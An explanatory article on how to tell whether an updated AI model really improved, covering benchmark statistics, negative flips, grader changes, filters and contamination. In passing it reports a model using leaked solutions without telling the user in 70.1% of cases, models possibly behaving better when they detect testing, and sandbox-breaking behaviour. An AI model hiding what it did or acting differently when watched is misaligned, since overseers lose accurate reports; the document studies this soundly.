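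On the safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities and that three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, a trade-off that a single measure of "safety ability" would obscure.

There are also reasons to summarize a model's ability with a single number. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may dominate models' performance because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models one capability number and used it to predict scores on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average.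 The errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. One number therefore seems adequate for broad trends but risky for choosing between two models with similar overall scores.

Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to fail some items, usually because the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel developed a method that uses this pattern to find wrong answer keys, and 95% of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious were mislabelled.

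Having few test takers also makes estimates of item properties less reliable. Examinations for people often have thousands of candidates, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models. When they fitted one benchmark separately on two halves of their models, the 25 items that separated models most sharply in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding a statistical assumption that discourages extreme values raised this to 68%. The shop couldn't estimate item difficulties from its two snapshots alone and would have to run many other models on its test.

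Abilities estimated this way also depend on which models and benchmarks are in the pool. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points to an alternative in which people or models rate the demands of each task against a rubric, so that a task's difficulty doesn't depend on which other models took it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also notes that it is unclear whether a language model taking a test resembles one person or a whole population.

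### Elo-style ratings

Some tests have no answer key. On Arena, a public website, people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings, usually on a scale that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Ratings from head-to-head comparisons follow the same S-shaped curve, with an opponent in place of a test item. A 400-point gap means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. Gemini 3.7 Flash is rated 1588 on Code Arena, a ranking for web development, and its predecessor is rated 1538. By the usual formula, this 50-point gap means the newer model should win about 57% of direct comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

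The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so their absolute level is a convention. Arena adds 1000 to its ratings and calls the change purely cosmetic. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1500 as its reference point, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) gives one version of GPT-4 a rating of exactly 1000. A rating of 1500 on one of these scales therefore can't be compared directly with a rating of 1500 on another.

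A rating based on head-to-head comparisons doesn't measure how often a model is right. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts a vote that both answers are bad as half a win for each model, the same as an ordinary tie. Two assistants that both got every refund wrong would therefore have the same ratings as two that got every refund right. *ArtifactArena* (2026) rates objects that models design by playing the objects against each other, and the average rating is always exactly 1000. If every model improved equally, no rating would change. Adding a few weak entrants would raise everyone else's rating, even though none of the others had changed. Holding one old model snapshot at a fixed rating avoids these shifts, but the other ratings are still only relative to that snapshot.

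### When scores reach the ceiling

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. In the two-parameter model, the information an item gives about a model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of passing. At a 99% chance, it takes about 25 items to provide as much information as one item at 50%.

Two snapshots that tie at the ceiling can therefore differ greatly in ability. Suppose their abilities are 5 and 7. They score 99.3% and 99.9% on items of difficulty 0, but 27% and 73% on items of difficulty 6.

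The GPT-5 system card reports that recent models scored close to perfectly on OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content, such as hateful material and illicit advice, and that the test was no longer useful for measuring incremental changes. For example, GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 scored slightly differently on items about personal data, which OpenAI attributed to noise. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results from the test and introduced a harder one, Production Benchmarks, which uses multi-turn conversations.

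The harder test did show differences between models. The faster GPT-5 model was significantly better than GPT-4o on two categories of illicit advice, and significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI told readers to expect lower scores because it had built the test to be challenging. Its o4-mini model scored 72.4% on threatening hate. A reader who compared that with the near-perfect results on the old test might mistake the effect of a harder test for a decline in safety.

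Saturated tests often stay in use. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models produce toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but safety researchers still used it widely after 2024. Such a test can still show that a model has got worse, but it can't show further improvement or establish that a model is safe enough for a particular job.

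### Linking an old test to a new one

Suppose the shop retires its refund test after a snapshot scores 95%, and the next snapshot scores 80% on a harder replacement. These scores don't show which snapshot is better. In item response theory, the zero point of the scale can be chosen separately for each test, so raising the new snapshot's ability and the difficulty of every new item by the same amount would leave the predicted score at 80%.

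Scores from two different tests can be compared only if the tests have something in common, such as a model that has taken both. One option is to run the old snapshot on the new test. If it scores 70% there, the new snapshot is ahead by 0.54 in log-odds. Assuming both tests measure the same ability and discriminate equally well, the new snapshot would score about 97% on the old test.

If the old snapshot is no longer available, the shop needs to keep some old items in the new test as linking items. If it keeps 20, both snapshots will have answered those 20, and the results connect the two scales. The items have to be hard enough that neither snapshot passes nearly all of them, and their wording and scoring must stay the same. If the answers have leaked into the new model's training data, the new snapshot will look better than it is.

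OpenAI published results for o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model on both its old and new tests. This lets readers relate scores on the two tests, but only weakly, because the old scores were so close to the maximum. DeepMind warns that the safety results for Gemini 3.7 Flash come from improved tests and are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a human baseline also loses much of its use when a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one.

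Ho and colleagues linked tests on a larger scale, using only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. With zero set at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. They suggest interpreting these numbers by comparison with familiar models, so that o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. The links are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where few models have yet done well, and they think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

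## What can a higher average hide?

When the shop expanded its refund test to 1,000 items, the score rose from 90% to 92%. At least three things could have produced that gain:

| What changed | Items that got better | Items that got worse | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item's pass rate rose from 90% to 92% | 1,000 | 0 | +2 points |
| The new snapshot learned a rule that 20 items depend on | 20 | 0 | +2 points |
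| The new snapshot fixed some items and broke others | 50 | 30 | +2 points |

The shop's item-by-item results showed the third pattern. A significance test does not reveal it, because the test only compares the number of gains with the number of losses. Kübler and colleagues can attribute a fall of as little as 0.3% to a real decline, but a snapshot that gained 80 items and lost 80 would show no decline.

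### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is usually the share of all items that flip this way, which is 3% for the shop. Some papers, including *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), instead divide by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 30 out of 900, or 3.3%.

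The measure comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4%. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips, from right to wrong, on 5.2% of the images with no change in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused negative flips on about 3%.

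A version that makes few errors can't have many negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. For the shop, the expected rate is 90% of 8%, or 7.2%. The actual rate of 3% is about 42% of that, so most of the new snapshot's failures, but far from all, occur where the old one also failed.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in language models trained further for particular tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.17 points, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the items were negative flips and slightly more flipped in the other direction. Moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by 8.3 points with 3.1% negative flips. Across the updates studied, smaller gains tended to come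 with more negative flips, so a nearly unchanged score is poor evidence that a model's behavior has stayed the same.

### Who is harmed when old successes disappear

Suppose all 100 of the old snapshot's failures involve missing purchase dates or two orders in one message. The shop knows this and sends every such request to a clerk, who corrects the refund, so no wrong refunds reach customers.

The new snapshot fails on 50 of those items and on 30 others that the old one handled correctly. The clerk still catches the 50 errors, but nobody checks the other 30 items, so wrong refunds reaching customers have gone from none to 30 in 1,000 even though the assistant's accuracy has risen by two points.

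Echterhoff and colleagues describe the same problem for individual users, who learn what a model can do and have to relearn it after an update. They also count changes from one wrong answer to another, since people may have found ways to cope with the old mistake. Yan and colleagues say that companies update their trained models only sporadically because updates risk breaking later processing steps.

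A prompt that works well with one model version can also work less well with the next. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used language models to judge how relevant a passage was to a search query, and changed the model while keeping the instructions fixed. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with human judges on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but under the first set of instructions it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly.

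Some losses matter only to certain users. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring program ignored superficial formatting. Software that expects an exact format could stop working because of differences that a person reading the answers might not notice.

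Sheng and Lu examined six updates of small open models for signs that could help predict which requests would go wrong, such as low confidence in an answer or a large shift in the probabilities the two versions assign to it. The best sign varied by task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between versions more often helped with harder mathematics and with code.

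They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips, but it also loses answers that only the new model gets right. Of the three cases they highlight, only one had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small programming test. A team with a record of cases the old model got right is better off rerunning them on the new model than predicting which ones will fail.

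### Separating real changes from luck

A model that passes an item half the time will often flip on it when nothing about the model has changed. To separate such flips from real ones, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology. Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed it in 1991 for deciding whether a patient's score had moved by more than measurement error. In Cacioli's version, a test item takes the place of the patient:

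$$\mathrm{RCI}_i=\frac{p_{i,\text{new}}-p_{i,\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}},\qquad S_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2+\mathrm{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of runs in which a version passes item $i$. SEM, the standard error of measurement, is $SD(p)\sqrt{1-r}$, where $SD(p)$ is the spread of pass rates across items and $r$ is the measurement reliability. Cacioli estimated $r$ by repeatedly splitting the runs into two random halves and checking how closely the halves agreed. An item counts as reliably improved if its index is above 1.96 and reliably worse if it is below −1.96. For the Llama models, $S_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.085, so an item that went from passing three of ten runs to passing six has an index of 3.5.

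The test consisted of 2,000 multiple-choice items from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli ran every item ten times on two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
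| Items reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Items with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Median size of a reliable change | 50 points | 90 points |

Scores thus fell on more than a tenth of the items despite net gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points. Most items didn't change, largely because both versions always passed them or always failed them. Cacioli excluded 1,048 such items for Llama and 1,348 for Qwen from a second analysis. Of the 652 that remained for Qwen, 47% improved, 39% deteriorated and 14% stayed the same. These higher rates of change apply only to the items on which a change could show up.

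The losses varied by subject. Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology but lost in physics, where about two items improved for every three that got worse. Qwen 3 gained in economics, physics and psychology but lost in law. Someone who chose Qwen 3 for legal questions because of its higher average would have chosen the version that was worse at answering them.

### How strong is this evidence?

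Part of the pattern is regression toward the middle, because an item that fails or passes all ten runs can move in only one direction. Among Llama items with a starting pass rate of 20% or less, 163 reliably improved and none deteriorated. Among those that started at 80% or more, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli points out that this effect doesn't depend on subject matter, so it can't explain why one model family got worse at physics and the other at law.

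The index also uses a single $S_{\text{diff}}$ for every item in a pair, though luck affects some items far more than others. For an item that both versions pass half the time, the difference between two sets of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.22, more than twice the Llama figure of 0.085. Some of the smaller "reliable" changes may therefore be noise. Cacioli reports that using separate errors for easy and hard items increased the number of changes classified as reliable. The size of the changes is better evidence that they are real, because luck could hardly account for a typical shift of 90 points.

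Cacioli's own comparison with chance is harder to interpret. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recounted the deteriorated items each time. For Qwen, 254 items had deteriorated, which is below the cutoff of 299 for the top 5% of shuffled counts, so chance could produce that many. But tossing a coin for the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changed items would give the same cutoff. The comparison therefore seems to test whether one direction dominates, and it may be little evidence of whether the changes are real.

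The Llama counts are inconsistent. The 10.3% of items that deteriorated equals 206 items, but the comparison with chance uses 270. Only the larger count exceeds the chance limit of 229.

Xu and Wu provide stronger evidence, from much more capable models. They ran 900 items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An item counted as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference passed a significance test that allowed for the number of items. To check whether chance could produce such changes, they shuffled each item's individual results between the two versions being compared. In at least 95% of the 1,000 shuffles, no item met the criteria.

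| Update | Test | Change in score | Items reliably improved | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

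Every row shows both gains and losses, as does Xu and Wu's direct comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages are probably higher than on most benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose tests where many items had mixed results. Popular tests such as MMLU-Pro had too few such items to qualify.

Xu and Wu also confirmed Cacioli's finding that single runs are unreliable for identifying changed items. For example, an item whose pass rate drops from 100% to 60% may still pass in a single run. When they picked one run per item at random, they found 175 apparent negative flips across their nine comparisons. The full data contained 202 reliable deteriorations, but only 87 cases were in both groups. About half of the items a team investigated from the 175 flips would not have reliably got worse, and the team would miss more than half of those that had.

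Cacioli estimates that just three runs per item are enough for a measurement reliability of 0.90 across the items as a group. Three runs can't establish whether one particular item has got worse, so the shop could run every item a few times and save longer series for items with suspicious results and the ones that matter most to it.

Averages over many benchmarks can hide losses too. Toloka, which publishes its own model rankings, reported in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of AI agents but scored about four points lower than GPT-5.5 on Toloka's own 711 business workflows. Many of the new failures came from unnecessary actions, such as opening a duplicate support ticket. Toloka collected the two sets of results months apart and can't rule out that hidden changes in OpenAI's service affected them.

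### Can an old score stand in for a new one?

Organizations sometimes skip retesting after an update and assume that the published score still applies. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, checked this assumption for scores related to trust. They tested three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests covering truthfulness, social bias and safety. Each test had 200 fixed items, which they gave to every model with three different prompts.

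Each change is the newer generation's score minus the older one's, with both scores averaged over the prompts. Four model lines, each updated twice and scored on five tests, gave 40 changes. The average change was 8.0 points, ignoring direction, and scores fell in 19 of the 40 cases (47.5%).

The Qwen line shows how much an average can conceal. These are its scores in percent, where higher is better:

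| Test | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 |
| BBQ (social bias in answers) | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 50.5 | 58.3 | 54.5 |
| ToxiGen (recognizing toxic text) | 71.3 | 66.0 | 61.7 |
| XSTest (which requests to refuse) | 74.2 | 65.5 | 63.7 |
| **Average of the five** | **55.8** | **61.2** | **49.5** |

From Qwen1.5 to Qwen2, the average rose 5.4 points, but the two safety scores fell by 5.3 and 8.7 points. One generation later, the large gain on BBQ had almost disappeared.

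Some of the 8.0 points must be luck. Even if no model had changed, scores would differ a little from one generation to the next, and those differences can't cancel out when their direction is ignored. To estimate the effect of luck, Fan and colleagues built a reference null, a simulation of the results with no real change. For each combination of line, test and prompt, they pooled the three generations' results into one pass rate, drew random scores for all three generations from that rate, and recalculated the mean change. Over 5,000 simulations, the mean change averaged 2.2 points and exceeded 3.3 in only one simulation in a thousand.

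The observed change is 3.6 times the simulated average. Fan and colleagues present this ratio as a description, not a significance test, because the simulation treats all results as independent, and they aren't. Every generation answered the same items, which reduces the effect of chance, and each model's results under the three prompts are related, which increases it. The mean change stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when they left out any one test or model line. It was 7.7 points for updates that kept model size the same.

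Four of the study's five tests were non-standard versions, and two of those used labels generated by a simple rule, so the scores can't be compared with published ones. Fan and colleagues did not check whether another 200 items would give similar results. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, ran in a compressed form and could write only 64 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, even when the prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning. Some of the drift may therefore reflect how well each generation performed in this set-up. The researchers kept only totals, so nobody can count the negative flips behind them.

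These limits make 8.0 points a poor forecast for any other model, but they do less to weaken the argument against reusing old scores. Reusing an old score assumes that the new version would score about the same, and under a fixed procedure that assumption often failed. Nearly half the changes were declines, so it isn't safe to assume that the new version is at least as good, either.

An old score can help a buyer decide what to test first, but it is much weaker evidence that a new version meets a requirement. If a buyer requires 65% on a bias test and the old version scored 70%, a drop of eight points, which is a typical change, would put the new version below the requirement. Scores change less in some model lines than in others (the mean change was 3.7 points for Mistral and 11.3 for Qwen), but the buyer can't know how much a particular update changed the score without running the test.

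Fan and colleagues recommend that developers publish the exact snapshot and test date with every score, and repeat the tests after any change to a model's weights (its learned parameters), size, fine-tuning, the way it splits text into tokens or the template that formats its conversations. Republishing identical weights would not require a new test. They don't propose retesting every set number of months, because their data concern releases and the gaps between releases varied widely.

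## What besides a better or worse model can move the score?

When the shop retests, the score may change for reasons other than a better or worse model. The refund assistant's score could rise from 80% to 86% because the staff rewrote the grader, or because someone posted the test's answers online before the developer trained the new snapshot. The new snapshot might also detect that it is being tested and answer more carefully than it does with customers. Similar causes can lower a score or hide a real improvement.

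### Changes in scoring

Suppose the rewritten grader accepts "20 dollars" as well as "$20". The staff can measure the effect of this change by running the new grader on the old snapshot's saved answers. If it passes 84 of them and the old grader passed 80, four points of the six-point increase came from the grader and two from the model.

Developers often revise their tests. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, one model (the investigator) puts the tested model into simulated situations and another (the judge) scores what it does. The audit had about 1,600 scenarios in Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and about 2,100 in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had also changed the investigators. Each report includes older models tested on that report's version of the audit, so a reader can compare models within one report, but not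 a July score with a September score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar warning about comparing its scores with those in earlier OpenAI reports. Nineteen days after publishing it, OpenAI replaced Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because the first runs had used a wrong configuration.

Even with an unchanged grader, a change in the model's style can move the score. HealthBench graders award points for each rubric criterion an answer meets, so longer answers have more chances to earn points. OpenAI estimated this effect by running several models at different verbosity settings, and now corrects for it:

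$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}-2.99\times\frac{\text{length}-2000}{500}$$

Length is the average number of characters in an answer. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so it loses 13.3 points.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw score** | 63.1 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| **Average length** | 2,904 | 4,222 | 2,645 | 2,275 | 2,313 |
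| **Adjusted score** | 57.7 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the best raw score of the five and the worst length-adjusted score. The adjusted score is not always more accurate, because the formula deducts as much for a warning the patient needs as for padding. The table does show that GPT-5.1 scored about one point higher than GPT-5 with answers 45% longer, a much smaller gain than extra length usually brings. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points before adjustment and 3.7 after it, so most of that gain did not come from length.

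How a benchmark scores unanswered questions can also reverse a comparison. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and lets models decline to answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, that model got 46.9% of the questions right, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, got about 49% right. But Sonnet 5 declined more often and got only 26.5% wrong, against 35.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones puts Sonnet 5 ahead, by 0.20 to 0.14. Which version is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

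The unit that a tester counts can also move the score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contain a factual error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. For example, a response with ten claims that are each wrong 2% of the time has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a response with thirteen claims that are each wrong 1.5% of the time has about the same chance.

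A grader's mistakes can affect one version more than another. When GPT-5.5's score for hate fell, for example, the grader had failed translations that OpenAI's policies allow. If both versions had translated the same texts, the mistake should have lowered both scores about equally. The gap suggests that GPT-5.5 translated more of the texts, or translated them in a way the grader flagged more often, and neither would make it less safe. Finding the grader's mistake required reading the failed answers.

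A model used as a grader may also favor models from its own family. Anthropic asked Claude models to grade examples of unacceptable behavior, sometimes telling them that Claude had produced the text and sometimes that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. A bias that small could matter when comparing models from different companies with close scores, but not when comparing two Claude versions that the grader treats alike.

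### Which model answered the question?

Commercial models often run behind filters that block some requests or send them to a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble such filters caused for testers of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters checked each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Most testers used the programming interface, which refused flagged prompts and let testers choose whether to retry them on Opus 4.8.

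The testing company Vals AI published scores under both rules. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8's answers included, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th with refusals counted as failures. The difference of about 38 points comes from questions that Opus 4.8 got right after the filters had blocked Fable 5. On Vals AI's overall index, which has fewer questions on the filtered topics, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points.

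The higher GPQA score measures the service with the fallback, and the lower one measures it without. Neither measures what Fable 5 itself knows. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, reports results separately according to which model did the task. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in. But the filters don't pick tasks at random, so the tasks left to Fable 5 may have been easier or harder than the rest.

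The filters that block requests can also change between versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. On a science test that counts refusals as failures, Fable 5.2 could score higher even if the underlying model knew no more science. A tester can reveal the filter's effect by publishing the share of prompts blocked for each version and comparing the versions on the prompts that neither blocked.

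Adding filters can make a safety score worse. When Anthropic repeated its behavioral audit of Opus 5 with filters on, several results declined slightly because the filters sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which behaved worse on many of the measures. Anthropic still considers the filtered system safer overall, since Opus 4.8 is less able to help with a dangerous request.

### Tests that reward a habit

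In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) and found that the March version usually called these prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. On a test made up entirely of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's default answer had changed and that the test was not evidence that it had lost an ability.

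Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added an equal number of composites, and accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an even mix, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The March result is well above 50%, which suggests that the March version did more than repeat one answer. The balanced test removed most of the apparent collapse but left a decline of 33 percentage points. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attributed part of that decline to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when prompted to.

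A recent Anthropic test has a similar weakness. Claude has to find out why a computing job is failing, and the evidence misleadingly points to a faulty machine. In every scenario, the right decision is to leave the machine running. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5, but Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7 being more reluctant to act, not to it investigating more thoroughly. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion in every scenario, which could reflect careful work, caution or both. Telling which would require scenarios where the machine really is faulty.

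If all the shop's test customers had bought their goods within the last 30 days, a snapshot that always refunded the full price would score 100%. To catch a snapshot that gives the same answer every time, the staff need items that call for a full refund, a half refund and no refund, with a separate score for each group. If one group's score rises while another's falls, the new snapshot may only have changed its default answer.

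### Leaked answers and training toward the test

Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's items and answers if they are public. A model can then pass an item by remembering the answer, which testers call contamination. Contamination tends to favor the newer of two versions because its training text is usually more recent, so copies and discussions of the items had more time to appear in it.

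OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a prominent case. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models.

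OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that worked only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%.

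A model that remembers the original fix can pass tests that require details the problem description doesn't clearly state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

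OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for leaked problems. GPT-5 had each problem's description, original fix and tests, and spent up to 15 turns trying to get the other model to reproduce details. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away. All three models reproduced specifics of some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of its description and the exact change that fixed it.

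This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much of the six-point rise came from memory. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its problems. That is a judgment, though the solved "impossible" problems support it. A tester could estimate the effect by writing new problems of the same kind and difficulty and running both versions on them. If the new snapshot gains ten points on the public problems and two on the new ones, memory probably explains most of the ten-point gain.

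OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The top score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some of them have tests weak enough to accept incomplete fixes, so flawed tasks can raise a score as well as limit it.

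Answers can also leak during the test. BrowseComp asks models to find obscure facts on the web, where they may come across the benchmark's own answers. Anthropic improved its method for detecting this and found 11 suspicious solutions in one set of results for Claude Opus 4.6. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The correction lowered the score only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

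Testers can't count on a model to report a leak. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the project's files, such as in a newer copy of the software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. A test that checked only whether the code worked would have counted these as ordinary successes, so testers need to check the record of which files the model opened.

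Even without a leak, a developer can raise a score by training a model on exercises that closely resemble the test. If the shop's supplier trained the new snapshot on thousands of short, tidy refund questions, the test score would probably go up, but customers who attach photographs or mention two orders might notice no difference. This need not be cheating, since training on relevant tasks is a normal way to improve a model, but the score then overstates how broadly the model has improved. One precaution is to make the tests different from the training exercises. Anthropic says that, except where marked, its tests for Mythos 5.1's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) don't use the same prompts, tools or detailed scenario designs as its training. OpenAI updated its GPT-6 Astra report to explain which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

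### Items that older models failed

Testers like to collect items that models fail, because items every model passes are of little use for measuring progress. But a test made from one version's failures puts that version at a disadvantage.

In the shop's 1,000-item test, the old snapshot failed 100 items and the new one failed 80, and 50 of these were the same. The staff could build a shorter, harder test from these failures in three ways:

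| Items kept | Number of items | Old snapshot | New snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 90% | 92% |
| Those the old snapshot failed | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Those the new snapshot failed | 80 | 38% | 0% |
| Those that either snapshot failed | 130 | 23% | 38% |

The same two snapshots can thus appear to show a huge improvement or a huge decline. Keeping the items that either snapshot failed is the fairest of the three. It removes only items that both passed, so the new snapshot still passes 20 more items than the old one, as it does on the full test, though the gain in percentage points is exaggerated.

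Luck makes the problem worse. Suppose a snapshot always passes 800 of the 1,000 items and passes each of the other 200 half the time. A single run produces about 100 failures. If the staff turn those into a new test and run the same snapshot on it, the snapshot passes about 50. Its score on these items has gone from 0% to about 50%, although the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results picked for being unusually bad tend to be better the next time, because bad luck helped produce them.

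The staff can remove the effect of luck by rerunning the old snapshot on the selected items and using only the new result. The old snapshot would still be at a disadvantage because the test targets its lasting weaknesses, so an equally good model with different weaknesses would score higher.

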